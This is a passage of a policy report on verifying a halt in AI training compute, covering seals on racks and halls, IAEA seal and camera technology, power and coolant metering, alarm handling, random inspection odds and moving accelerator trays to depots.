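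In a sealed hall, inspectors can restart the affected racks and repeat the electronic test. This shows whether the accelerators are there, but not whether someone used them during the gap in monitoring. Suppose the seals and cameras of a hall with 100,000 H100-equivalents fail for 36 hours, and restarting the hall takes a day, as assumed earlier. The remaining 12 hours are enough for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the treaty's limit. A recount would not reveal this, so the inspectorate would need other evidence, such as electricity records from the grid operator, to rule out a training run. A failed seal on a single rack is much less serious, because one rack would need about 40 days to reach the limit.

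A recount in a depot is more conclusive than one done in place, because nobody could have run the racks where they stood, but it is harder to do properly. To do more than read stickers, inspectors would need a test bench that supplies each tray with about 10 kilowatts of power and liquid cooling, and technicians able to run a tray outside its rack.

If the only seal on a depot with 25,000 trays failed, inspectors would have to test about 2,900 trays to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 24. At an hour per tray, ten benches running day and night would take 12 days. If the depot were divided into 25 separately sealed compartments and only one seal had failed, inspectors would need to test 117 trays, which would take about half a day.

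Inspectors would discover large thefts, the most urgent kind, much sooner. A thousand stolen trays could reach 10^24 FLOP within 17 hours of being reinstalled. In an undivided depot, about 75 random tests would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of discovering such a theft, and the ten benches could complete them in less than eight hours.

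## Sealing accelerators where they stand

Inspectors can rely on the opening count only while the seals stay intact, so they first have to decide how much hardware to put behind each seal.

### Choosing the boundary

Inspectors could seal every tray, rack, row or hall, or only the outside of the building. Smaller enclosures need more seals, but a breach of one exposes fewer accelerators. The table compares these options for 100,000 Rubin GPUs in racks of 72, assuming rows of eight racks and a building with four equal halls. The last column gives the time the exposed accelerators would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, using the same training assumptions as before and excluding restart time.

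| Boundary | Enclosures | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 25,000 | 4 | 2 years |
| Rack | 1,389 | 72 | 40 days |
| Row of eight racks | 174 | 576 | 5 days |
| Hall | 4 | 25,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Building | 1 | 100,000 | 42 minutes |

Sealing every tray would in theory give the best protection, since a thief could not remove even one tray without breaking a seal. But a single site would need 25,000 seals, and the IAEA verified only 27,900 worldwide in 2021.

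Racks are a more practical unit to seal. Most cabinets open at the front and the back, so 1,389 of them need about 2,800 seals. At two minutes per seal, a full check takes about 93 hours. Checking every seal monthly would still mean about 33,000 checks a year, more than the IAEA's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

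Checking a random sample of the racks would save inspectors little work. Two racks could reach the treaty's limit in 20 days, so inspectors have to be able to detect as few as two racks with broken seals on each monthly visit. By the sampling formula used for the inventory, they would need to check about 1,080 of the 1,389 racks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

The halls have few doors, so inspectors can afford expensive seals there that send an alert as soon as a door opens. It makes sense to put cheap seals on the racks as well, so that inspectors have less to recount if a door seal fails.

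A seal covers an opening, and someone can avoid it by going through the panel beside it. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) covers ways of making the enclosure itself show damage. It notes that inspectors can check a small enclosure by eye more easily than a large one, which may have a back or an underside that nobody can reach. Data halls have this problem too, because racks stand side by side and hide each other's side panels.

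The enclosures also belong to the owner, who may not allow inspectors to paint or modify them. Some racks are open frames or have mesh doors, so inspectors would need to bring their own covers. Smartt and Gastelum describe several materials that might work. The IAEA uses equipment cabinets with a powder-coated finish that makes repairs easier to see. Sandia National Laboratories, where both worked, has envisioned shrink wrap with varying printed patterns that inspectors would photograph and compare later. For an existing metal cabinet, an eddy-current instrument can measure how the metal responds to a magnetic field, which changes if someone cuts or rewelds it.

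A hall is harder to enclose than a rack, because pipes and cables pass through its walls and there may be space under the floor or above the ceiling. But an idle hall can stay dark and empty, so light sensors or infrared detectors would detect an intruder. They would need to keep a record that nobody can erase, or the intruder could switch the lights off again and leave no trace. Smartt and Gastelum warn that everyday industrial work scratches tamper-indicating surfaces, but a switched-off hall should have very little such work.

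### The sealing sequence

Scher and colleagues leave the methods for keeping hardware off to the inspectorate. The steps below are a sketch based on ordinary data-centre practice.

The owner has to secure its data before the inspectors' tests, because those tests run the inspectors' software on the owner's machines. The accelerators' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the drives in the trays keep theirs, which may include customer records or model weights, the numbers that a training run produces. The owner can copy and erase the drives, encrypt them and keep the key, or remove them. Removing them gives staff a reason to carry boxes out of the hall during the count, so encryption or erasure is easier to supervise.

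Owners also need protection from inspectors, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises for inspections of monitoring equipment. The draft treaty bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a facility where they monitor a training run, and the same rule would suit a sealed hall. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring existing AI hardware, goes further and requires that confidential data never leave the site, even encrypted.

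The inspectors then test the rack, and the owner shuts it down. Technicians cut the power at the rack, preferably by removing a connector as well as opening the breaker, and the inspectors seal the empty connection. A software shutdown alone is not enough because servers usually contain a small controller that stays on as long as the rack has electricity, and an operator can use it to start the machine from another building.

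This step is more important for accelerators than it would be for plutonium, which has to leave its container before anyone can make a weapon from it. An accelerator can do forbidden work behind a locked door with its seal intact. Inspectors therefore need a seal on the rack door as evidence that nobody removed a tray, and another on the disconnected power supply as evidence that nobody ran one.

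Inspectors could also seal the power further upstream, at the switchboards. If each switchboard carries 2.5 megawatts, 100 would feed the whole 250-megawatt site. But the same switchboards may supply the fire alarms and the inspectors' cameras, in which case the owner would have to move those to a separate circuit before anyone could seal the switchboards in the off position.

Next, staff unplug the network cables between racks and pack them in crates, which the inspectors seal. The 72 accelerators in each rack stay linked through the rack's own switches. But until they recabled the hall, anyone who broke in would have 347 separate racks, each needing 40 days to reach the limit. Replacement cables are ordinary commercial products, so removing the originals would only slow a determined government.

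Handling the coolant is the step most likely to cause an argument. The owner could keep the cooling loops full and run the pumps from time to time, or drain and dry the loops. Coolant that stands still for months may corrode the narrow channels that carry heat away from the chips, or let bacteria grow in them, and a badly dried loop could be damaged too. The manufacturer's advice should probably settle what is safe for the hardware.

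If both options are safe, the inspectorate should prefer draining because it makes a restart slower. Suppose drained loops, missing power connectors and boxed cables raised the restart time from the one day assumed earlier to seven. A hall of 25,000 Rubin GPUs would then need about 171 hours to restart and reach the limit, and an inspectorate that takes six days to respond would have about 27 hours to detect the breach. The owner would also need a week to restart when the halt ended, which reduces the main advantage of leaving the hardware in place.

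The inspectors can now close the valves and doors and seal them. Sealing valves is an old practice. A photograph in Wagman's *Small device, big effect* shows an IAEA inspector sealing one in August 1967 at a plant in New York State that reprocessed reactor fuel. If a team needs half an hour for each rack, ten teams working eight-hour days will take about nine days to finish the site. Each night they would need temporary seals on the unfinished racks and someone in the hall.

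The inspectors record each seal's number and photograph in the register, together with the rack it closes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers inspections for American export controls, recommends that before the visit companies supply a list of serial numbers, a rack map and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The rack map would also help the inspectors find each seal again.

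Finally, the inspectors, the owner and the host government sign the register and each keep a copy. The owner could not then claim a year later that a rack had been half empty from the start, and the inspectors could not blame the owner for damage they had recorded on the first day.

### Access for upkeep

Switched-off racks should need little attention, but staff still have to control the building's humidity, look for leaks, test the fire alarms and sprinklers, and maintain the backup batteries and switchgear. If the coolant loops are full, someone also has to look after the pumps. The best solution is to leave as much of this equipment as possible outside the sealed area.

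Maintenance staff will still have to enter the hall for some work. If the racks have their own seals, staff can do this without touching the accelerators, but they have to unseal the hall door and someone has to reseal it afterwards. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes the same difficulty at a planned Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff would seal and unseal casks about once a day for decades. The IAEA lets operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both, so its inspectors would have to be present for the other step.

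If each hall in a four-hall data centre had one maintenance visit a week, an inspector would have to attend 208 times a year. A resident inspector could easily do that. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Emergency entry needs a separate rule, because firefighters cannot wait for an inspector. The draft treaty lets owners move chips in an emergency if they notify the inspectorate as soon as practicable. A similar rule for entry would have to require a check of every rack seal in the hall afterwards, so that an owner could not use a small fire as an excuse to tamper with the racks.

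### The IAEA's seals and where they would go

Passive seals have no power supply. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) describes them as typically cheap to attach and read, but unable to give a timely warning because someone has to visit to check them. Active seals contain electronics that can report an opening immediately, but they usually cost more and may need maintenance. Around 2006, the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals and 2,000 active ones a year.

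The metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s, is the oldest seal in regular use. An inspector threads a wire through the door or lid, brings the ends together in a small metal base, and snaps a copper cap over them. The inside of the cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which the IAEA photographs before it issues the seal. To check the seal, an inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the photograph.

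This type of seal is simple, cheap and robust, but each check uses up a seal, and inspectors get the result only after they have left the site. In a data hall it would suit things that should stay closed until the halt ends, such as crates of cables and capped coolant pipes.

The field-verifiable passive seal is meant to replace the metal seal. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, explain that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and that the metal seal was hard to replace because it was so much a part of how inspectors work. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and inspectors can attach it without tools. When attaching it, they take three reference photographs with a handheld reader, which also records who attached the seal, where and when. On a later visit they photograph it again and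 compare the pictures on the spot. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023 and eventually to retire the metal one.

This is the natural choice for rack doors, because inspectors would have about 2,800 of them to check and could not sensibly cut off and replace that many metal seals on every visit. The automatic records would also save a lot of copying of serial numbers by hand, which would be bound to introduce mistakes at this scale.

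The COBRA seal uses a cable of many plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the cable then produces a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs to compare on later visits. The IAEA says it usually pairs COBRA seals with metal ones to improve reliability, and that it was deploying about 2,000 COBRA seals a year in 2016. Hymel notes that COBRA seals take longer to install and cost more than ordinary wire seals.

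The COBRA seal's plastic fibre does not conduct electricity, so the seal is a good fit for switchboards. Inspectors could also put one on each main coolant valve, with a metal seal beside it. They could read the COBRA seals on each visit and remove the metal ones only if something looked wrong.

The electronic optical sealing system, or EOSS, is the active seal most relevant to a data hall. It sends a pulse of light round a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records the time, date and duration of every opening of the loop. If anyone opens its casing, it erases the secret keys that authenticate its data, so nobody can use it to send believable reports. Inspectors can query it remotely and link it to cameras. Its main batteries last two years, about as long as the longest halt Buterin has in mind. For a longer halt, the inspectorate would have to replace the batteries or provide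 outside power.

According to the IAEA, the loop can work at lengths of more than 1,000 metres. A single fibre could in principle run past the front doors of all 1,389 racks, which are 60 centimetres wide and would span about 830 metres without the aisles. If that loop triggered an alarm, inspectors would know only that someone had opened a rack somewhere on the site. Using one loop for each row of eight racks would narrow the search but require 174 seals. The IAEA can connect up to 32 seals in a chain, so six chains would be enough.

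| Place | Seal | Number for 100,000 accelerators | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall doors and loading bays | Electronic | 24, at six openings per hall | Remote |
| Rows of racks | Electronic, one loop per row | 174 | Remote |
| Rack doors | Field-verifiable passive | about 2,800 | Photographs on site |
| Switchboards | COBRA, paired with a metal cap | 100 pairs | Photographs on site, cap at headquarters |
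| Cable crates and capped pipes | Metal cap | depends on the site | At headquarters after removal |
| Unfinished racks overnight | Adhesive | as needed | By eye the next morning |

The adhesive seal in the last row is a tape that shows damage when someone peels it off. The IAEA uses it only for periods of up to 24 hours.

If money were short, the electronic loops on the rows would be the first thing to drop, because the hall doors would still give an alarm and the passive seals would show which racks an intruder had opened. But the row loops are the only seals in the table that would reveal, before the next inspection, misuse by someone allowed in the hall, such as a maintenance contractor.

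### What an intact seal proves

An intact, genuine seal on an undamaged enclosure shows that nobody has used the sealed opening since inspectors closed it. IAEA inspectors have to examine the enclosure and the wire as well as the seal, because someone could get in through a hole in the back of a cabinet without disturbing the seal.

A seal cannot show that the hardware behind it is real. If the prosecutors' account of the Super Micro case is right, sealing that warehouse would have put a large number of dummy servers under seal.

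A seal also cannot show that nobody altered the hardware before sealing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that inspections, cameras and seals can help reveal tampering with chips, but that there is a clear limit to how thorough such inspections can be. For idled accelerators, this matters mainly if the inspectorate wants to rely on the chips' security features after the restart.

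Hymel's slides include the warning "Seals are not locks!", and a government can break them, as North Korea and Iran have done. Accidental breakages would be far more common. If accidents damaged one seal in 200 each year, the rack seals alone would produce about 14 false alarms a year, each requiring inspectors to check 18 trays. Inspectors cannot tell from a broken seal who broke it or why, and once they were used to accidents, they might dismiss a deliberate break as another one.

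The greatest difficulty is that the inspected government controls the building. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, contrast this with ordinary security, where the people who install the alarms also own the building. In international inspection, the potential cheat owns it, is always there, and often has unsupervised access to the inspectors' equipment. They estimate that a government can draw on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual thief or small group. They also point out that the host's staff may have to attach the seals while the inspectors watch, because of concerns about espionage.

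Independent testers have defeated many types of seal. Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested them, and he and Maerli argue that international inspection can still work, but only if inspectors use seals correctly. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. Procedure therefore matters more than the choice of device, and a cheap seal will be more useful than an expensive one if the inspector using it compares every photograph carefully and the other inspector is careless.

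In a data hall, inspectors should keep unused seals in their own custody, attach them themselves wherever the host allows it, and choose the order of checks on the day. They should also replace even undamaged seals from time to time, since a seal that stays in place for years gives a cheat years to study it. The new passive seal makes this easy to neglect because inspectors no longer have to remove it to check it. The inspectorate could test its staff by occasionally planting a faulty seal and seeing whether they notice.

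Even well-run seals should not be the only protection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guarding, access control and inspection rather than relying on tamper-evident seals alone. In a sealed hall, cameras and power meters would provide much of the additional evidence.

### The cost of an occupied hall

One objection to sealing accelerators in place is that it idles the building as well as the chips. A site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would leave its cooling plant and 250-megawatt power connection unused for the whole halt. The owner could not easily fill the spare space with ordinary servers, because they would need the power and cooling that the inspectors had disconnected. Also, under the draft treaty, governments are to avoid keeping AI chips and unrelated computers in the same facility.

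The grid operator could lend the hall's unused power capacity to other customers during the halt. That would also help the inspectorate, since a cheat would need to get the supply back before restarting the hall. Owners would resist if they doubted they would get the capacity back, so the government would probably have to guarantee its return or pay compensation.

An owner who prefers sealing would reply that the hardware is safest if nobody touches it. The racks at such a site weigh around 2,800 tons, and moving their trays to a depot means handling 25,000 trays on the way out and again on the way back. If technicians damaged one tray in 200 each time, to take an illustrative rate, about 250 trays containing 1,000 accelerators would need repair or replacement. Sealing the hall would avoid nearly all of this handling, and the owner would not have to find room in another data centre when the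 halt ended.

The reply is convincing for a halt of a year or two but weaker for a longer one, because the building and its power connection keep their value much longer than the chips do.

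## Watching sealed halls between inspections

Cameras and meters usually let inspectors find out remotely why someone opened a sealed door. They may also reveal an intruder who avoided the seals.

### How the IAEA's cameras work

The IAEA relies on cameras because keeping people on watch around the clock would be too expensive. The cameras take still pictures instead of video, which saves battery power and makes the record easier to analyse. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on what the camera covers. Long intervals are enough in a store where a thief would need a crane to remove anything.

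The IAEA requires a camera to take at least two pictures of any item that someone moves, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. A camera can also start recording when its view changes, or when another device, such as an electronic seal, signals it.

The camera's housing is designed to reveal tampering, and a protected core inside it contains the optical sensor and the secret keys. The camera signs its pictures with these keys so that inspectors can check where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the pictures. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) recommends signing data at the sensor, because ordinary commercial equipment can then store and transmit it. Even the owner's network could carry the pictures, since the owner could delay or block them but could not change them unnoticed.

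A signature does not prove that the scene was real, however, because someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens. This is a particular risk in an idle hall, where the picture should never change. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter this. Inspectors could also switch on a random pattern of lamps remotely and check that the next picture shows it.

Pictures either stay on site until an inspector collects them or go to the IAEA over the internet or by satellite. Software checks the signatures, looks for black frames and picks out pictures in which something moved. Inspectors then compare those pictures with the work the operator declared. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency has authorised deep-learning software for this review at seven Canadian facilities, and the software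 substantially reduces the time inspectors need.

### Cameras in a switched-off hall

The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas, where little happens that inspectors could mistake for a removal. A switched-off data hall is similar. The four-hall site described earlier would need 24 cameras for its doors and loading bays and another 87 to put one on each pair of facing rows, 111 in total. The IAEA had just over 1,400 cameras worldwide in 2016, and a few dozen such sites would need more than that.

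Someone carrying a tray can pass through a door in a few seconds, so the door cameras need to take about one picture a second. At that rate, 24 cameras would take 62 million pictures in 30 days. An inspector looking at ten pictures a second would need more than 1,700 hours, but software could discard nearly all of them because they show no movement. One picture a minute is probably enough in the aisles if removing a tray takes several minutes.

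The cameras also need light, but the hall has to stay dark for light sensors to detect an intruder. Infrared cameras would solve this, as would lamps that come on when something moves. The IAEA already has a battery-powered lamp to back up ordinary lighting, because pictures taken in the dark are useless as evidence.

Laser curtains detect anyone entering a defined area, and they work in the dark. The IAEA had installed them at five nuclear facilities by the end of 2024 and regards them as an efficient alternative to sealing every cask of nuclear material in a store. In a data hall, a curtain below the ceiling would detect someone coming in from above, which door seals would miss.

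### Power, heat and network traffic

Cameras show people moving about, but a restarted accelerator looks much like one that is switched off, so power meters are better at detecting use. In a sealed hall, inspectors only have to work out from the readings whether the chips are running, not what they are doing.

The table uses an illustrative idle load of 100 kilowatts per hall, for lights, dehumidifiers and occasional pumping. Inspectors would have to measure the real load after the shutdown. The power figures include cooling and other site overheads, so the racks would draw somewhat less. The coolant column assumes water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the racks.

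| Restarted hardware | Extra power | Multiple of the hall's idle load | Coolant flow | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tray | 10 kW | 0.1 | 0.24 litres per second | 2 years |
| One rack | 180 kW | 1.8 | 4.3 litres per second | 40 days |
| 10,000 accelerators | 25 MW | 250 | 600 litres per second | 7 hours |

Running a single rack would nearly triple the hall's power consumption, and running 10,000 accelerators would be obvious. If the dehumidifiers switched on and off in 50-kilowatt steps, their normal variation would hide a single tray, but that tray would have to run for two years to reach the treaty's limit.

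Meters on the 100 switchboards would be far more sensitive than the site meter, because a disconnected switchboard should carry no current. If the half-per-cent error assumed earlier for the site meter applied to its full 250-megawatt scale, that error would hide six running racks, which could reach the limit in about a week.

The switchboard meters would also detect power from the site's backup generators, which a meter on the grid connection would miss. An owner might still run a cable from the lighting circuit, or run electric heaters for months so that inspectors get used to a high idle load, then replace the heaters with racks. Inspectors should therefore agree on a limit for the idle load at the start and meter the lighting and dehumidifiers separately.

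Heat provides a second check. The IAEA monitors some research reactors by calculating their power from the measured temperature and flow of their cooling water. Fournier explains that a reading above the declared power could mean the reactor has produced plutonium. The same temperature and flow sensors would work on the main coolant pipes of a data hall. If the owner has drained the pipes, any flow is suspicious.

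Network sensors are less useful. A sensor on the hall's outside connection would detect someone operating the machines remotely, but a crew inside could bring in data on drives and train a model without any connection.

Satellites could detect only a large restart. If the heat from 10,000 accelerators left through one hectare of roof, it would average 2,500 watts per square metre, more than twice the intensity of midday sunlight. One rack would add only 18 watts per square metre through the same roof. Cooling towers would weaken both signals because they release much of the heat as water vapour.

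*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They would be most useful for spotting lorries at a loading bay, newly delivered generators, or activity at a hall whose accelerators are supposed to be in a depot. The IAEA also uses satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud.

### From alarm to visit

Suppose a door seal opens at 12 a.m. on Monday. Under the earlier assumptions, the hall could restart within a day and pass the treaty's limit about three hours later, so someone has to cut the power by 3 a.m. on Tuesday. The procedure below is a sketch of how an inspectorate might use those 27 hours.

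The door seal sends an alarm, and the nearest cameras start taking a picture every second. A duty officer at the inspectorate checks the maintenance calendar and phones the site manager and a contact in the host government, both of whom must be reachable at any hour. If the pictures show a known technician beside a leaking pipe and the switchboards carry no current, the officer can accept the explanation for now. An inspector still has to check the rack seals and reseal the door.

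The officer sends inspectors immediately if nobody answers within an hour, if the cameras go dark or if a switchboard carries current. A resident inspector could arrive within another hour. A team 12 hours away would arrive with 14 hours to spare. If the host took 24 hours to admit the team, as the draft treaty allows for challenge inspections, two hours would remain. The inspectorate therefore needs a standing right of entry to declared sites, and preferably a way to cut the power remotely.

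Most alarms will be false. The site would have 24 door seals, 174 electronic loops on the rows of racks, 111 cameras and 100 switchboard meters. If each caused one false alarm a year, the duty officer would deal with more than one a day. That is manageable if the officer only has to look at pictures, but too many if each one requires a visit.

A sensible rule is to check a single alarm remotely and send someone when two different sensors in the same place go off. If every row's seal loop and camera each gave one hour-long false alarm a year, the two would overlap by chance on some row of the site about once in 25 years.

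Ignoring every alarm that a second sensor did not confirm would be a mistake. If two sensors each had an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting an intruder, at least one would go off in 99 per cent of intrusions, but both would in only 81 per cent.

### When a camera fails

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems were more than 99.9 per cent available in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability from the number of failures per use. If one camera in 1,000 failed each month, a site with 111 cameras would have about 1.3 failures a year.

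The IAEA's 2011 handbook describes collecting data every night on the condition of remote equipment, which lets technicians repair many faults before inspectors lose any records. A nightly check is too slow for a hall that can restart in a day, because a cheat could disable a camera just after one check and have almost 24 hours before the next. Each sensor should send a signed message every few minutes, and the inspectorate should treat a missing message as an alarm.

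If a camera fails, inspectors do not have to recount the trays as long as the seal loop on the same row stayed closed and the switchboard carried no current. Without a second measure, they might have to check all 6,250 trays in the hall. For nuclear material that is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers credible diversion routes with two devices that fail in different ways and would have to be defeated by different methods, such as a seal and a camera.

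The devices must be independent in practice. Two cameras on the same power supply can fail together, and so can a camera and a seal that report through the same network cable. Separate batteries and transmission routes would prevent most accidental failures of this kind.

Redundant equipment does not help if the government orders all of it removed, as Iran has done with IAEA cameras. But equipment left in place can be valuable when inspectors cannot travel. The IAEA says its monitoring systems helped it maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of counted material, at sites where access was difficult, particularly in Ukraine.

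### Scheduled, random and short-notice visits

Inspectors still have to visit, if only because someone might have found a way to deceive the sensors. Scheduled visits suit work that needs preparation, such as photographing the seals on every rack, but an owner who knows the date can break the rules the day after.

For random visits, the inspectorate draws dates in a way that makes every day equally likely, whenever the last visit was. If it makes v visits a year, the chance of no visit on a given day is 1 − v/365. Over T days, the chance of at least one visit is therefore approximately:

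P = 1 − e^(−vT/365)

Suppose an owner secretly restarts four racks, which need ten days to reach the treaty's limit. With 12 random visits a year, vT/365 is about 0.33 and P is 28 per cent. Twelve visits on known monthly dates would give no chance of catching the run in progress. If no visit falls during the run, the next one might still reveal broken seals, but only after the run had finished.

| Length of violation | 12 random visits a year | 26 visits | 52 visits |
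|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (a whole hall restarted) | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 days (four racks) | 28% | 51% | 76% |
| 40 days (one rack) | 73% | 94% | more than 99% |

Random visits are therefore a reasonable defence against small, slow violations, but they are almost useless against a fast restart, which an alarm has to detect. Even 12 visits a year would be a heavy commitment by nuclear standards. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024 across more than 1,300 sites, an average of roughly two per site.

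The figures also assume that visiting inspectors notice the violation and can stop it immediately. If each visit had an even chance of revealing the four racks, P would fall from 28 to 15 per cent. If inspectors always noticed the racks but stopping the run took six days, only visits in the first four days would help, and P would be 12 per cent.

Random visits are more valuable when combined with sensors. If a cheater had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving all the sensors for ten days, 12 random visits a year would reduce the chance of escaping detection to about 7 per cent.

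Sandia National Laboratories describes a camera system for the joint nuclear inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, which makes unannounced inspections. Up to two hours can pass between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival at the place they want to see, so the cameras take pictures at short intervals during that time. A data hall would need the same arrangement, because its owner could easily switch off a few racks and close the doors within two hours.

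### Keeping the monitoring confidential

Owners and governments have reasons to dislike this equipment. Cameras could record a commercial hall's layout, customers' labels and the faces of staff, and in a military hall they could reveal the building's purpose. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. Plant operators also worry, according to Sandia National Laboratories, that an inspectorate's remote access to its own equipment could become a way into the plant's other systems.

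Monitoring exposes much less confidential information when the hardware is off, because there are no customer workloads to observe and a power meter shows little except that the hall is idle. Most of the remaining risk comes from the cameras. They could store full pictures on site and send only an alarm and a few signed frames when something moves. The inspectorate's equipment could run on its own network, unconnected to the owner's.

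Owners might also want the pictures to defend themselves against a false accusation. The IAEA's newer cameras have four separate channels, each with its own interval and triggers, so several parties can each have their own record.

The IAEA does not normally give individual governments detailed information from its equipment. It does share some data with the authorities of the country where it collected them, case by case and on condition that its conclusions remain independent. In a system introduced in 2009, the operator or government must submit an encrypted declaration before it receives the data. A similar rule for data halls would stop an owner from changing its declaration to match the camera images.

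Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, goes further and proposes data centres whose operators can prove to outsiders how the site is configured and what it is running. Chips would cryptographically confirm their identity and software, and third parties would have access to tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. Aarne says this still needs research and precise standards. Only the cameras and access controls would help while the hardware is idle, because switched-off chips cannot run the cryptographic checks.

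The host might also suspect that the inspectors' equipment was built for spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends thorough vetting and tight limits on sensors in data centres. To allow this vetting, inspectors could bring several identical cameras and let the host choose one to take apart and another to install. Inspectors would then need a way to check that the host had not altered the installed camera.

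Military sites are the hardest case because the draft treaty allows less physical access there, which could mean no cameras inside the halls. Inspectors could still seal the outer doors, install laser curtains, which record no images, and meter the power and coolant lines outside. But an alarm would be harder to clear. Without pictures or rack seals, a single failed door seal would put a hall of 25,000 accelerators in doubt, and the government might not let anyone in to count them.

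A government that wants this kind of privacy could agree in exchange to make the hall slower to restart, for example by draining the coolant and storing the power connectors under seal at another site. If restarting took seven days instead of one, the inspectorate would have time to negotiate access before a forbidden run could finish.

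## Moving accelerators to a depot and back into service

Moving accelerators to a depot goes further than storing only their power connectors at another site. Removal starts with the same opening count and tests as sealing. A large site takes weeks to clear, and the hall has to stay sealed while crews empty it, so an inspectorate that chose depots would still need most of the seals and cameras described above for the first month or two.

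Most of the handling instructions below are for the GB300 NVL72, the predecessor of the Vera Rubin rack. Both racks have 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and 72 accelerators, so the steps should be similar. Crews may work faster on the Vera Rubin trays, which have no internal cables or hoses.

### Emptying a rack

Technicians drain the coolant first. Lenovo, which sells the GB300 rack, has published draining instructions for another of its water-cooled servers. In that procedure, two or more technicians switch off the unit that pumps the coolant, close two valves and disconnect the hoses. They then fit a bleeder valve to the pipework and open it slowly, so that the pressure inside pushes the coolant out. Afterwards they keep the ports clean and dry and put the covers back on.

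These instructions are for repairs, and storage for a year or more is harder on the hardware. Water left in a tray's cold plates, the channelled metal blocks that cool the chips, could corrode them, as in a sealed hall, or freeze. Lenovo ships new racks without water and under pressurised nitrogen, and the cooling-equipment maker Vertiv (2024) fills its rack pipework with nitrogen at about one atmosphere above normal pressure. Crews could dry the loops and fill them with pressurised nitrogen too. A gauge left on the pipework would then show any leak before anyone refilled the loops.

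Staff then unplug the cables. The heavy power leads can take two people to pull out, according to Lenovo. There are also many smaller connections. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post by a company that installs data centres, gives a figure of 1,908 per rack, including power. Staff should label both ends of every cable, because sorting them out two years later would take far longer.

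They should also label each tray with its rack and slot, and keep the trays from one rack together. This makes the recount easier and helps the owner get support from Lenovo, which supports the rack as a whole and asks for its serial number. The owner should keep a copy of the firmware, the built-in software that controls each part, because Lenovo warns that some clusters need particular versions and that replacing a part may mean updating the firmware.

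Workers then remove the trays one at a time. In its guide to the older GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) warns that a rack can tip over when someone slides equipment out, and tells users to anchor it first. A compute tray weighs 29 kilograms, so Lenovo requires a lift if one person removes it alone. Static electricity can ruin a circuit board without leaving a visible mark, so NVIDIA recommends working at an antistatic bench, or at least wearing a wrist strap connected to bare metal on the server.

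### Whole racks or separate trays

Crews could instead roll out the whole rack, though its weight is uncertain. The trays, management switches and empty cabinet that Lenovo lists add up to about 0.88 tonnes, without the power shelves, pipes and cables. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026) gives 1.36 tonnes for the complete rack. HPE, another manufacturer, gives 4,161 pounds, or 1.89 tonnes, for a fully loaded rack of the same type with coolant.

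Manufacturers also disagree about whether it is safe to move a loaded rack. IBM's *Rack safety* says that for a long journey the owner should restore the rack to its original configuration, pack it in the original material or an equivalent, and bolt it to a pallet. IBM allows only professional movers to handle racks above 227 kilograms. An older HP manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Mode of receiving and delivery*, forbids moving HP's tallest racks with equipment installed. Lenovo delivers the GB300 rack with its trays already fitted, so it must be possible to move that rack loaded with the right packaging. Owners who threw away the crates would have to order new ones, perhaps while many other owners were doing the same.

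The GB300 rack is 2.29 metres high, about 16 centimetres too tall for a standard seven-foot doorway even without a pallet. The depot's floor would also have to bear about three tonnes per square metre under each rack.

The table estimates the work for 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 racks. No published figures exist for emptying a hall of this kind, so all the labour times are assumptions. The truck figures assume that each truck can carry 20 tonnes and has space for 26 pallets. A truck can then take either 26 pallets of 20 trays, at 35 kilograms per packed tray, or ten racks, at two tonnes per packed rack.

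| Work per rack | Compute trays only | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power, drain and dry | 4 person-hours | 4 person-hours |
| Label and unplug cables | 4 | 4 |
| Pull out and dry 18 trays, or fill the rack with nitrogen | 6 | 2 |
| Pack, scan and seal | 6 | 8 |
| **Total per rack** | **20** | **18** |
| Crew-days for the site (two people, eight hours) | about 1,740 | about 1,560 |
| Working days with 50 crews | 35 | 31 |
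| Truckloads | 49 | 139 |

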